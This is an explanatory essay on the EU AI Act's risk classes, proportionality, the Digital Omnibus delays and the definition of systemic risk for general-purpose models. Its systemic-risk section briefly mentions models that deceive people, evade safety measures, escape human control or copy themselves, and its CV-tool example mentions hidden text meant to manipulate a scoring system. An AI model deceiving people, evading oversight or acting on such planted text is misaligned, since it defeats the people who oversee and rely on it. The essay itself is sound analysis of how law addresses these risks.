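# Risk classes, systemic-risk models and proportionality in the EU AI Act

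## What the AI Act regulates and what EU law means by proportionality

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. The Commission's *AI Act* overview describes it as the world's first comprehensive law on AI. Because it is a regulation, it binds companies in every member state without national laws to transpose it. According to Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689*, the Act was meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, and to keep member states from each writing different rules for AI.

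The AI Act is organised around the principle that the higher the risk, the stricter the regulation, as the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains in its guide *Risk levels*. Legislators applied this principle separately to AI systems and to general-purpose AI models, with a different way of grading risk for each.

### Whom and what the Act covers

Most duties fall on providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses a system in its work. A company that builds a CV-screening tool is a provider, and an employer that uses it to screen applicants is a deployer. Importers and distributors also have duties, as do manufacturers that sell AI as part of their products.

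Article 2 of the AI Act, in the Future of Life Institute's annotated edition, covers a Californian provider that sells in the EU, as well as firms abroad whose systems' output is used in the EU. The Act does not apply to systems exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, to AI built solely for scientific research, or to people who use AI privately. It also excludes research and testing before a product reaches the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. Free and open-source systems are exempt unless they are high-risk, prohibited or subject to transparency duties. Some of these exclusions are not based on risk. An autonomous weapon can do more harm than a CV-screening tool, but it is excluded because national security remains the responsibility of the member states.

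An AI system, as Article 3, in the European Commission's online edition, defines it, is a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. A general-purpose AI model is something narrower and earlier in the chain: a model that "displays significant generality", performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and can go into many different products. Large language models are the standard example. A model is not yet a system. According to Recital 97, in the Future of Life Institute's edition, it needs further components, such as a user interface, to become one. (Recitals are the numbered reasons at the front of an EU law. They help courts to interpret the articles but impose no duties themselves.)

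This difference is why the Act grades systems and models separately. How much harm a system can do depends heavily on its use, so the Act sorts systems by use into four classes, from prohibited to minimal risk. A model has no single use. The same language model can be part of a spam filter, a tutoring program and a tool that ranks job applicants, and its provider may not know about all three. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research service briefing updated in October 2026, therefore describes the law as regulating systems by their risks and models by their capabilities. The most capable models, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk", carry extra duties.

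The Commission's 2021 proposal graded AI by use, and the Council and the Parliament added a chapter grading general-purpose models during the negotiations. A company that builds its own model into its own high-risk product and sells it must meet the duties for both the model and the product. Recital 97 makes an exception for a model that a firm uses purely internally, if the use is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect anyone's rights, but the exception does not cover systemic-risk models.

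### When the duties apply

The rules take effect in stages, and an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI (Regulation (EU) 2026/1744), has moved some of the dates. It appeared in the Official Journal of the European Union on 24 July 2026 and entered into force three days later.

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and the original list of prohibited practices |
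| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules; the Commission's enforcement powers over providers of general-purpose models, including fines |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems in listed areas of use, such as recruitment |
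| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems in products that other EU safety laws already regulate |

Providers of general-purpose models thus had duties for a year before they could be fined. The two high-risk dates are later than in the Act's original timetable, under which all its rules would have applied by August 2027. According to the official recitals reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the rules were delayed because technical standards and national authorities were late and compliance had become a heavier burden than legislators expected. The European standards bodies missed their deadline of April 2025 and then an extended one of August 2025, according to the European Parliament briefing. The first harmonised standard for the Act came out only in October 2026.

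### What counts as risk

Article 3(2) defines risk as a "combination" of how likely harm is and how severe it would be. In *Risk levels of AI systems*, a guide from the Austrian regulator RTR, harm includes physical, psychological, social and economic damage, both to individuals and to public interests such as democracy and the environment.

The definition calls risk a "combination" of probability and severity but does not specify how to combine them. The usual method is to multiply them. A system with a 1 in 100 chance of causing a harm of size 1 and a system with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of causing a harm of size 10,000 would then both score 0.01. But the definition does not require regulators to treat the two alike, and they may give the rare disaster extra weight. The Act also supplies no unit for comparing a broken leg with a discriminatory hiring decision. Teichmann points out in *Risk,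 Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* that the Act sets no numerical threshold for harms such as bias or loss of privacy, and so leaves developers, standards bodies and regulators to decide how much of them is acceptable.

### The proportionality test

The principle of proportionality predates the AI Act and ranks above it in EU law. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, developed it in its case law, apparently modeling it on German administrative law. Max-EuP's *Principle of Proportionality* (2012), an encyclopedia entry, traces it back to a 1956 judgment. The principle is now part of the EU's founding treaties. Under Article 5(4) of the Treaty on European Union, the content and form of EU action "shall not exceed what is necessary to achieve the objectives of the Treaties".

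In practice the proportionality test has three steps, which *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock et al., 2026) explains in plain terms. Its two lead authors work at the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, but they wrote in a personal capacity.

1. A measure must be suitable: it must serve a legitimate aim, consistently and with at least a minimum of effect.
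2. It must be necessary: no less restrictive measure would work equally well.
3. It must be balanced: its burden must not clearly outweigh its benefit, even if it has passed the first two steps.

The Court used nearly the same formula in *The Queen/Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food, ex parte FEDESA and Others* (1990), and added that legislators with a choice of several appropriate measures must use the least onerous one.

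Judges apply these steps leniently when the question is technical. In the Court of Justice's *Afton Chemical Limited v Secretary of State for Transport* (2010), a British producer of a metallic fuel additive called MMT challenged EU limits and labelling rules for it. The Court held that legislators have broad discretion where technology is complex and still developing. Judges may intervene only if the legislature made a manifest error, misused its powers or manifestly exceeded its discretion, and they may not substitute their own reading of the science for the legislature's. The Court upheld the limits on MMT. Administrators have similar discretion. Mougan and colleagues cite a line of cases from 1991 to 2018 in which the Court gave EU institutions room to judge complex technical matters. A ruling that upheld every duty in the AI Act would therefore be weak evidence that the duties fit the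 risks well, since it would establish only that there was no obvious mistake.

The AI Act states the principle more specifically than the Treaty does. Under Recital 26, in the European Commission's edition, legislators should tailor the rules "to the intensity and scope of the risks that AI systems can generate". The recital then lists the resulting measures as bans, requirements for high-risk systems, and transparency duties, all of which belong to the Act's grading of systems by risk. The list does not include general-purpose models, so the best-known statement of the Act's risk-based approach does not by itself explain how heavy the duties on models should be.

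The precautionary principle, which often conflicts with proportionality, allows EU legislators to act against a possible serious harm before the science is settled. Its treaty basis is Article 191(2) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, as the Solicitors Journal's *Social skills* notes in its account of *Afton*, where the evidence on MMT was inconclusive. Weak evidence makes a burden harder to justify under proportionality, but precaution lets legislators impose it anyway if the possible harm is grave enough. The Advocate General, who advises the Court, tried to reconcile the two principles in *Afton*. In a passage reproduced by FRA, the EU's fundamental rights agency, the Advocate General accepted that legislators who guard against risks to human health can hardly ever be accused of manifestly disproportionate measures, but treated such restrictions as provisional, to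 be lifted once new findings allay the fears. The Regulatory Review's *European Court of Justice Fails to Scrutinize Precautionary Principle* reports critics' complaint that the principle gives policymakers little guidance while widening their discretion. Teichmann finds precaution in the AI Act's bans and proportionality in its graded duties. That is roughly right, although the ban on social scoring seems to rest more on a judgment about values than on any gap in the science.

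### An example: auditing spam filters

Suppose legislators wanted to stop AI spam filters from discarding legitimate messages, so they required every provider to hire an outside auditor each year, at a cost of €50,000. The Act requires no such audit, and the cost is invented. Spam filters are a standard example of minimal risk.

The audit is probably suitable, because an auditor can measure how often a filter throws away real mail and the provider can then correct the filter. But the rule would have to be consistent. If it covered filters that firms sell separately but not those built into the big email services, it would miss most of the mail and might fail at this first step.

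An audit is necessary only if no less burdensome measure would work as well. Providers could instead run a standard set of test messages themselves and publish the error rate, for perhaps €2,000. If that works as well as an audit, the audit is unnecessary and fails the proportionality test. If firms would overstate their own results and auditors would catch them, the cheaper measure is less effective and the audit passes this step. Necessity concerns only the choice between ways of achieving an aim, not whether the aim is worth achieving.

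The third step does this, and the audit fails it. The usual harm is that a message goes to the junk folder, where its recipient can still find it, and €50,000 per provider per year is a lot to pay to make that slightly less common. At €3,000 the answer would be less clear, and a court would probably leave the choice to the legislature.

### Proportionate to what?

The example held fixed how bad the harm is, who pays for the audit, and what the law is for, but each of these can vary. People call a duty "proportionate" with any of them in mind, often without saying which.

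A duty can be proportionate to the risk, which is the sense used in Recital 26. The €50,000 audit begins to look reasonable when it applies to a tool that ranks job applicants rather than to spam filters, because a wrong result can ruin an applicant's career and the applicant may never find out. In this sense, two equally dangerous systems call for equal duties, regardless of who provides them or how large the company is.

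A duty can instead be proportionate to the capacity of the firm that bears it. The same audit is a negligible expense for a company with a billion mailboxes but could close a firm of four people. Mougan and colleagues include this in the balancing step, where they weigh burden relative to the provider's size and capacity. The Act also takes size into account. Under Article 17(2), as amended by the Digital Omnibus, providers of high-risk systems must run a quality management system that is "proportionate to the size of the provider's organisation", though never with less rigour than the protection of the public requires. The two senses of proportionality are easy to confuse because a bigger firm's product usually reaches more people, so size and risk often increase together. They conflict when a small company builds something dangerous, since proportionality to risk then calls for heavy duties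 and proportionality to capacity calls for light ones.

Finally, a duty can be proportionate to the aim of the law, the only one of the three senses that Article 5(4) of the Treaty spells out. In Recital 176 of the European Commission's edition, the legislators say that the Act "does not go beyond what is necessary" to achieve its objective. That objective combines a working internal market, the uptake of trustworthy AI, a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights, and support for innovation. A single reporting form for all 27 member states might therefore be proportionate to the internal market aim but unrelated to the danger of any particular system.

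The Treaty test is also one-sided. It forbids EU institutions to do more than their aim requires, but it is much less useful against a law that does too little, because a weak duty needs only enough effect to count as suitable. A duty far too light for a catastrophic risk could therefore pass all three steps, and anyone who thinks it too light has to base their argument on the risk rather than on Article 5(4).

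The Digital Omnibus combines these senses of proportionality in one law. Its recitals justify the new ban on AI that generates intimate images by the severity of the harm to victims, an argument from risk, and simpler paperwork for smaller companies by the administrative burden on them, an argument from capacity. The postponement of the high-risk duties also rests on burden, but it benefits large firms as much as small ones. It does not reflect lower risk either, since a CV-screening tool is no less likely to wrong an applicant before December 2027 than after it.

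## The four risk classes for AI systems

An AI system's class depends mainly on its intended use, which the provider states in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The same software can therefore fall into different classes. A program that infers emotions from faces is illegal if an employer uses it to check whether staff are bored, but legal, though heavily regulated, if it serves a medical purpose.

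Guides to the Act usually describe four classes: prohibited, high-risk, subject to transparency duties, and minimal risk. The Act itself does not set out this scale. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) count only three levels in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, because legal scholars dispute that the transparency duties mark a separate level. These duties can also apply to systems in other classes. For example, a medical emotion reader is high-risk, and its user must also tell people that it is running.

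### Prohibited practices

Article 5 lists the practices that nobody may sell or use AI for. The original list bans:

- manipulating people with subliminal or deceptive techniques
- exploiting people's age, disability or poverty to distort their behaviour
- social scoring that leads to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment
- predicting that someone will commit a crime from profiling or personality traits alone
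- scraping faces indiscriminately from the internet or CCTV to build recognition databases
- inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons
- inferring traits such as race, religion or sexual orientation from biometric data
- live facial recognition and similar identification by police in public places, with narrow exceptions such as an imminent terrorist threat

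The first two bans apply only if the practice causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to, so someone has to estimate the probability of harm. Most of the other bans apply no matter how unlikely harm is.

On 2 December 2026 two more bans began to apply. One covers AI systems, often called "nudification" apps, that make realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The other covers systems that make child sexual abuse material. The legislators cite both the severity of the harm and the scale of abuse that such systems enable, in recitals reproduced by the Future of Life Institute.

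A provider breaks these bans if the system is meant to produce such material, or if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get it to do so without significant technical modification and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. A deployer breaks them only by using a system to produce it on purpose, so an accidental image does not count. The ban on intimate material does not cover cartoons, medical uses, or edits that do not expose more of the body, such as brightening a photo.

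The second case is unusual because the legality of a general image generator depends on its safeguards as well as its purpose. Output filters, refusal training and detection of abusive accounts can all keep it legal. It is less clear how effective these safeguards must be, because the article requires them to "reliably prevent" the material, while the recital also accepts measures that sufficiently reduce its likelihood.

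### High-risk systems

A system can become high-risk in two ways. The first is through the EU product safety laws listed in Annex I of the Act, which cover products such as medical devices, lifts and toys. An AI system is high-risk under Article 6(1) if it is one of these products or a safety component of one, and if an independent body must also assess the product before sale. According to the Open Legal Blog Archive's (2026) summary, the Commission's draft guidance treats this test as deliberately narrow.

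The Digital Omnibus narrowed the definition of a safety component. Systems that serve only convenience, efficiency or performance no longer count unless their failure would endanger health and safety. Software that stops lift doors from closing on a passenger is therefore a safety component, but software that only shortens the wait for a lift is not. Legislators said the old definition could have made more systems high-risk than a risk-based approach justified. They also moved machinery to a separate part of Annex I, where most of the Act does not apply directly. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules, to apply by August 2028.

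A system can also be high-risk under Annex III, which lists sensitive uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Only certain uses in each area are listed. In employment, these include filtering job applications, evaluating candidates, and deciding on promotion or dismissal.

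Articles 9 to 15 contain the main requirements for high-risk systems. For a CV-screening tool, they would mean roughly the following.

| Article | Requirement | For a CV-screening tool |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Risk management throughout the system's life | Work out how the tool could wrong applicants, including through foreseeable misuse, and reduce those risks |
| 10 | Suitable, representative data | Check past hiring data for bias, for example against older applicants |
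| 11 | Technical documentation | Describe the design and tests in enough detail for an authority to assess them |
| 12 | Automatic logs | Record events so that someone can later trace what happened |
| 13 | Information for deployers | Tell employers how accurate the tool is and where it works badly |
| 14 | Human oversight | Let a recruiter understand a score and override it |
| 15 | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Resist CVs with hidden text meant to raise the score |

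The provider must also run a quality management system and show that the tool conforms to the Act before selling it. For recruitment tools, the provider assesses conformity itself, without an outside auditor. Employers must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the tool, and tell applicants that it is being used.

Article 9 requires the provider to remove or reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible, control those it cannot remove, and inform deployers about them. The risk that remains after these measures is the residual risk. Suppose tests show that a hiring tool rejects qualified applicants who have taken parental leave 6 percentage points more often than others. The provider stops the tool from penalising career gaps, which cuts the difference to 1 point, and warns recruiters about the remaining difference. Under Article 9(5), the provider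 may sell the tool only if this residual risk is acceptable, both by itself and together with the tool's other residual risks. The Act sets no numerical threshold, so the provider first judges whether 1 point is acceptable, and an authority may later disagree.

### When a CV tool is not high-risk

A system on the Annex III list can still escape the class. Article 6(3), which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, exempts a system that poses no "significant risk of harm" to health, safety or fundamental rights, including because it does not materially influence a decision. The European Commission's *Article 6* page gives four conditions, of which a system must meet at least one:

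- it performs a narrow procedural task
- it improves the result of work that a human has already completed
- it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a human properly reviews it
- it does preparatory work for an assessment

A recruitment tool might read 500 applications, score each candidate from 0 to 100 and show the recruiter the top 20. It is high-risk because it filters applications and evaluates candidates, and none of the four conditions applies. The other 480 candidates may lose their chance at the job without a human having read their CVs.

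If the provider removes the scoring, the tool only translates CVs into the recruiter's language and puts them into a common layout, and the recruiter reads all 500. This is preparatory work, so the provider can declare that the tool is not high-risk. The provider must document its reasoning before putting the tool on the market, enter the tool in an EU database, and show the assessment to authorities that ask for it. The Digital Omnibus kept the database entry but dropped the summary of the provider's grounds, so outsiders have less to check.

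The exception does not apply if the tool profiles people. In EU data protection law, profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as performance at work, health, preferences or behaviour. If the translation tool also labelled applicants "likely to leave within a year", it would be high-risk again, even if the provider called the label preparatory and left every decision to the recruiter. A recruiter with 500 CVs has every reason to rely on the label, and a judgment about a person can influence a decision without formally making it. The rule also stops providers from exempting themselves by arguing that their particular profiles are harmless. It probably covers some harmless tools too, such as one that guesses which office an applicant would prefer.

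A provider also cannot easily avoid the high-risk class by splitting a product into small parts. Under the Commission's guidelines, as the law firm Freshfields describes them, a component stays outside the class only if it is genuinely separable, does strictly procedural or preparatory work, and does not contribute to the high-risk purpose. A CV parser that feeds a scoring program would fail that test.

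### Transparency duties and minimal risk

Article 50 deals with the risk that people will be deceived. Providers must design chatbots so that people know they are talking to a machine, unless that is obvious. Providers of generative AI must mark its output so that software can detect it. Deployers must label deepfakes and tell people when they use emotion recognition or biometric categorisation on them. They must also label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Generative systems on the market before August 2026 had until 2 December to comply with the marking rule.

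All other systems are minimal-risk, including spam filters and the AI in most video games. The Act sets no specific requirements for them but encourages voluntary codes of conduct. Companies that provide or use any AI system must still help their staff learn to understand it, though since the Omnibus they no longer have to guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

### How legislators drew the lines

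Legislators designed the classes to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, and fixed them before any particular system came to market. They published no calculation, and Gasiola and colleagues found no specific method for calculating risk anywhere from the Commission's 2021 impact assessment to its 2025 guidelines. In the impact assessment, the Commission wrote that it could not quantify effects on fundamental rights, at least not in monetary terms. Article 7 lists criteria for adding uses to Annex III, but legislators never explained how they used those criteria to draw up the original list.

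In *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Martin Ebers, a professor of IT law at the University of Tartu, concludes that the Act is not as risk-based as it purports to be. The paper acknowledges support from CCIA Europe, a technology industry association, which is a reason to read it with some care. Its main arguments, though, rest on the text and history of the Act, which anyone can check.

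Ebers first objects that the categories are fixed. A program that finds duplicate records can fall under Annex III just because of the sector that uses it, and its provider must then show that it qualifies for the exception. A health app that does not legally count as a medical device may escape the high-risk class even though it affects patients. The Act also covers both machine learning and predictable, rule-based software, though rule-based software is easier to control. These mismatches are real, but the requirements for high-risk systems are more flexible than the rules that decide which systems are high-risk. Human oversight under Article 14, for instance, must match the system's risks, autonomy and context, so a simple rule-based tool should need less of it.

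Ebers also objects that the Act considers harms without weighing benefits. EU law on medical devices, by contrast, lets a manufacturer argue that a device's benefits outweigh its risks. Suppose an opaque neural network finds more tumours than a program that doctors can interpret. Under the device rules, its accuracy may justify its opacity, but it is unclear whether the AI Act accepts that justification.

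Gasiola and colleagues read the Act differently. They think its exceptions show that legislators considered benefits. For example, the Act bans emotion recognition at work but permits it for medical and safety reasons, presumably because legislators thought those purposes were worth the intrusion. Legislators therefore did weigh benefits, but in advance and for whole categories. This answers the charge that they ignored benefits altogether, but the maker of an unusually beneficial system still has no general right to a lower risk class on that ground.

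The third complaint is that the risk classes rest on thin evidence. According to Ebers, the Commission relied heavily on public consultations instead of studying AI in use, while admitting that good evidence of harm was scarce. The Council and the Parliament then added bans and high-risk uses with little explanation, and Ebers calls the result a largely arbitrary political compromise. Ebers seems right about the facts, but "arbitrary" is too strong, because a new technology has a short record of harm and the precautionary principle exists for such cases. Still, precaution justifies a provisional list better than a permanent one. The Commission can remove uses from Annex III and change the conditions of the Article 6(3) exception without new legislation, and Ebers wants it to use these powers on the basis of evidence. The quality of the list will depend more on whether it does so than on how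 legislators first wrote it.

### Can anyone calculate the risk?

An obvious alternative would be to calculate each system's risk by multiplying the probability P of each possible harm E by its severity s and adding up the results:

Expected risk = Σ P(E) × s(E)

Gasiola and colleagues show that each part of this leaves a lot of room for choice. Probability depends on what counts as an event. Suppose a CV-screening tool has a 0.01% chance of wrongly rejecting any given applicant because of their ethnicity. If it processes 50,000 applications a year and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one such rejection during the year is about 99.3%. Both figures are correct, and a provider that wants a lower risk class will prefer the first.

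A provider could also make its product appear safe by collecting little data. Some statisticians estimate the probability of an event from how often it has occurred in the data, so a harm that nobody has recorded gets a probability of zero. Gasiola and colleagues call such manoeuvres "risk hacking" and warn that they could put systems in too low a class if providers and deployers choose the method.

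Severity has no obvious unit of measurement. Ebers argues that an act either violates a right or does not, with no degrees in between. Gasiola and colleagues reply that judges already compare how serious different interferences are, and sometimes put a price on them. In *Bindl v Commission*, EU judges awarded €400 to a person whose data had been unlawfully transferred to a third country. Putting a price on damage to democracy makes little sense, but it is often possible to rank interferences by seriousness, and a system of risk classes may need only that.

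They suggest that the Act implicitly puts severity first. A regulator using this approach asks how bad a harm would be, and estimates its probability only if the harm is bad enough. The Act's text fits this fairly well. Police use of live facial recognition is illegal whatever the odds of harm in a given case. Annex III lists uses with serious consequences, and Article 6(3) then excludes systems that are unlikely to cause them. But this is an interpretation of the text, and nothing shows that legislators followed such a method. A regulator who screens out small harms at the start could also miss their cumulative effect, as when each post in a social media feed may harm a user's mental health very slightly.

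### Grading by scenario

Novelli, Casolari and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Assessment*, working from drafts of the Act, would keep the four classes but assign them by scenario. The same system could be high-risk in one setting and minimal-risk in another. They adapt a framework from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, and look at four things:

- hazard, the source of the harm, such as biased data
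- exposure, the people, goods or rights that the hazard could affect
- vulnerability, whatever makes those people more likely to suffer, such as age or poverty
- response, the safeguards that already exist, such as data protection law

These factors interact. For example, unrepresentative data does more damage when a model fits its training examples too closely, and even more when people have no way to complain about the result.

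A proportionality test follows, based on a formula by the legal theorist Robert Alexy:

W = (I × Wx) / (C × Wy)

Here, I measures how much a risk class would interfere with the value that the system serves, such as an employer's freedom to run its business. C measures how important it is in this scenario to protect the competing value, such as equal treatment. Wx and Wy are the general weights of the two values. Novelli and colleagues score interference at 16 for a ban, 4 for the high-risk class, 2 for transparency duties and 1 for minimal risk, and use the same scale for importance. A result between 1 and 4 is acceptable. The class is too strict if the result is above 4 and too lenient if it is below 1.

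The formula often leaves several risk classes acceptable, as the CV tool shows. Assume that both values have equal general weight, so that Wx and Wy cancel out, and that the need to protect applicants is "severe", which scores 4. The high-risk class then gives 4/4 = 1 and a ban gives 16/4 = 4, so both are acceptable. If the need is only "light", which scores 1, then minimal risk, transparency duties and the high-risk class give 1, 2 and 4, and all three are acceptable. The formula can exclude a class that is badly wrong, but the scores are themselves judgments. Novelli and colleagues accept that nobody can assign binding numbers to fundamental rights in advance, and offer their numbers as an aid to decisions.

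### The case for fixed categories

Novelli and colleagues concede that broad categories make systems easier to approve and monitor, and that a finer method may give companies too little guidance. This is a serious advantage of broad categories. A start-up that plans to sell a CV-screening tool can read Annex III and know before it writes any code that it should budget for the high-risk duties. Under scenario grading, the tool's class might depend on who buys it and could change with the next customer.

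Fixed categories also make enforcement easier. An official can often tell from a sales brochure that a product ranks job applicants. To check a claim that the product does so with low risk, the official would need logs, test data and a statistician, and would have to repeat the work for each setting. National authorities would do much of this work under the scenario proposal, so France and Poland might put the same tool in different classes. A fixed list also leaves less room for risk hacking, since the provider does not choose the formula.

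The drawback of using a list is that some systems are put in the wrong class and the list becomes outdated. The Commission can amend Annex III by itself, but a new ban under Article 5 requires a full legislative procedure. The ban on nudification apps, for example, came only after the apps were widely used.

Fixed categories seem the better way to decide who has duties, provided the Commission keeps the list up to date. Scenario analysis is more useful after that decision, when a provider has to work out under Article 9 what could go wrong with its own product. Novelli and colleagues also propose this use and consider it more feasible than redoing the Act's whole risk classification.

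### What the postponement did to the grading

Because the high-risk duties were delayed, the Act's bans and transparency duties apply in December 2026 but the requirements of Articles 9 to 15 do not. A shop's chatbot must make clear that it is a machine, while a program that ranks job applicants does not yet have to meet the Act's standards for data, accuracy or human oversight. Clancy (2026), in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*, reported that banks had gained time on their high-risk systems but still had to disclose chatbots to customers from August. For now, the Act therefore regulates some lower-risk systems more heavily than some higher-risk ones, although other laws, such as those on data protection and discrimination, still apply to both.

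The reform drew criticism from both sides. According to Stan (2026), in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*, industry found the EU's wider deregulation drive too slow, while digital-rights groups thought it went too far. AlgorithmWatch, one such group, objected in *The AI Omnibus* that the EU had reopened the law before some of its most important safeguards had begun to apply.

In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), Vera Lúcia Raposo argues that the Act's faults lie in its design and that new dates do not fix them. The technical standards are supposed to work across fields as different as healthcare and policing, so a standard that suits one may be nearly useless in another. Few independent bodies are qualified to assess a product under several EU laws at once. A company that does not know which procedure applies to it may still not know in December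 2027. But Raposo praises the nudification ban because legislators identified a specific problem and fixed it.

Raposo is right that a delay alone does not solve any of this, but probably overstates the importance of the missing standards. Caroli points out in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus* that standards are voluntary and that companies can show compliance in other ways. The law does need national authorities to enforce it, and many member states had not fully set them up. If that was the larger obstacle, the extra time could help, provided that governments use it to finish setting up these authorities.

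Article 111(2) exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. According to the Omnibus's recitals, the exemption also covers later units of the same type and model if one unit was lawfully sold before the deadline. A CV-screening tool launched in November 2027 could therefore stay on sale to private employers for years without meeting Articles 9 to 15, while an identical tool launched two months later would have to comply from launch. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. The rule also gives providers a reason not to redesign an old system, even if the redesign would make it safer.

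## What the Act means by systemic risk

The Commission's 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models. The Council added a provision on general-purpose AI to its version of the law in December 2022, a few days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and in June 2023 the Parliament proposed duties for what it called foundation models. That autumn France, Germany and Italy asked for codes of conduct instead of binding rules. Under the compromise of December 2023, every provider of a general-purpose model has some documentation and copyright duties, but only providers of the most capable models have to manage risks. The legislators called the danger that distinguishes those models "systemic risk".

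A model can pose systemic risk before anyone uses it. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues argue in *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) that the model underlying a hiring tool may pose such risk during training if it is developing capabilities that would let it deceive people or evade safety measures.

### The parts of the definition

Article 3(65), in the European Commission's edition, sets three conditions, and a risk must meet all of them to be systemic.

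The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. Article 3(64) defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models, so the standard depends on how a model compares with others. In its non-binding *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission expects the required level to change as models improve.

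The risk must also have a significant impact on the Union market, because of the model's reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Since foreseeable harm is enough, regulators do not have to wait for harm to occur.

The risk must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, meaning the companies that build on a model and sell the results. If 300 companies put the same model into their products, a dangerous flaw in the model may affect all of those products. A fault in one hospital's own scheduling software could hurt many patients, but it would not spread this way.

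The legislators' examples are in the European Commission's edition of *Recital 110*:

- deliberate misuse, and loss of control over models that do not follow human intentions
- easier access to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- offensive hacking, such as finding and exploiting security flaws
- models that control physical systems or interfere with critical infrastructure
- models that copy themselves or train other models
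- harmful bias and discrimination
- disinformation and loss of privacy that threaten democratic values and human rights
- a chain reaction that could affect a whole city, community or field of activity

The list is open-ended and unranked, and it includes both biased output and weapons of mass destruction. According to the same recital, systemic risk grows with a model's capabilities and reach. It also depends on factors such as the model's autonomy, its access to tools, how the provider releases it and whether users can remove its safeguards.

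The European Commission has described systemic risk more broadly in some documents than in others. In December 2024, its question-and-answer document *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) gave four examples: weapons development, loss of control, large-scale discrimination and large-scale disinformation. A later version kept only weapons and loss of control. This change may not mean that the Commission had narrowed the concept, because its July 2025 announcement of its guidelines, reprinted by the news site EUbusiness, still mentioned risks to fundamental rights.

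### Three readings of "specific"

Most of the legal difficulty comes from the word "specific". Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, distinguish three readings. Under the first, a systemic risk is of a kind that only the most advanced models carry. Under the second, it is a risk that is markedly greater in those models than in lesser ones. Under the third, it is any risk that comes from what advanced models can do, such as writing text or generating images, even if older models can do the same things.

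Two invented cases show how much the choice matters. Suppose an older model gives would-be attackers a 1 in 1,000,000 chance per year of starting an epidemic, and the newest models raise this to 10 in 1,000,000. Suppose also that employers use both old and new models to sort CVs, and that each model wrongly denies 2,000 people a job interview every year.

| Reading of "specific" | Help with starting an epidemic | Bias in sorting CVs |
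|---|---|---|
| Kind: only the most advanced models carry the risk | Not systemic, because older models carry some of it | Not systemic |
| Degree: the risk is markedly greater in them | Systemic | Not systemic, because the risk is the same in both |
| Any risk from what they can do | Systemic | Systemic |

Hacker and colleagues read "specific" as a matter of degree, although they would prefer a more open definition. If it meant a distinct kind of risk, almost nothing would qualify, because older models can already give some help with cyberattacks or disinformation campaigns. Reading it as a matter of degree also fits the rest of the Act. Article 3(2) defines risk as a combination of probability and severity, which can be larger or smaller, and Recital 110 describes systemic risk as growing with capability.

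The broadest reading fits the Act less well, because regulators identify high-impact capabilities from benchmarks and training compute, and they would need neither to find out whether a model can write text. The Commission's guidelines also support a narrower reading, since they let a provider argue that its model poses no systemic risk by showing that it falls short of the most advanced models.

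The text does seem to describe a difference of degree, and this reading is more convincing because it comes from scholars who wish the law were different. But Article 3(65) does not specify how much greater the risk must be or which models to compare against. Suppose each generation of models is 30% more dangerous than the last. After nine generations the danger is more than ten times as great, yet a provider that compares its model only with the previous generation could claim every time that the increase is too small to matter. It would be more sensible to compare it with models well behind the frontier.

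It is also unclear who decides which models are at the frontier. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* that providers' own criteria still partly determine what "frontier" means. Providers also choose which test results count as conclusive and when to stop testing, and they do not have to report these as choices they made. The AI Office can demand documents and run its own evaluations, but a definition based on "recorded" capabilities still depends on the quality of the records.

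### The same term in finance and platform law

Economists used the term "systemic risk" long before the AI Act. Kaufman and Scott's much-cited definition, which Hacker and colleagues quote, is the risk that a whole system breaks down, as opposed to its individual parts. The classic case is the bank runs of the 1930s, when local bank failures set off others across the financial system. EU law has defined the term for finance since 2010, originally as a risk of disruption in the financial system that could seriously harm the internal market and the real economy.

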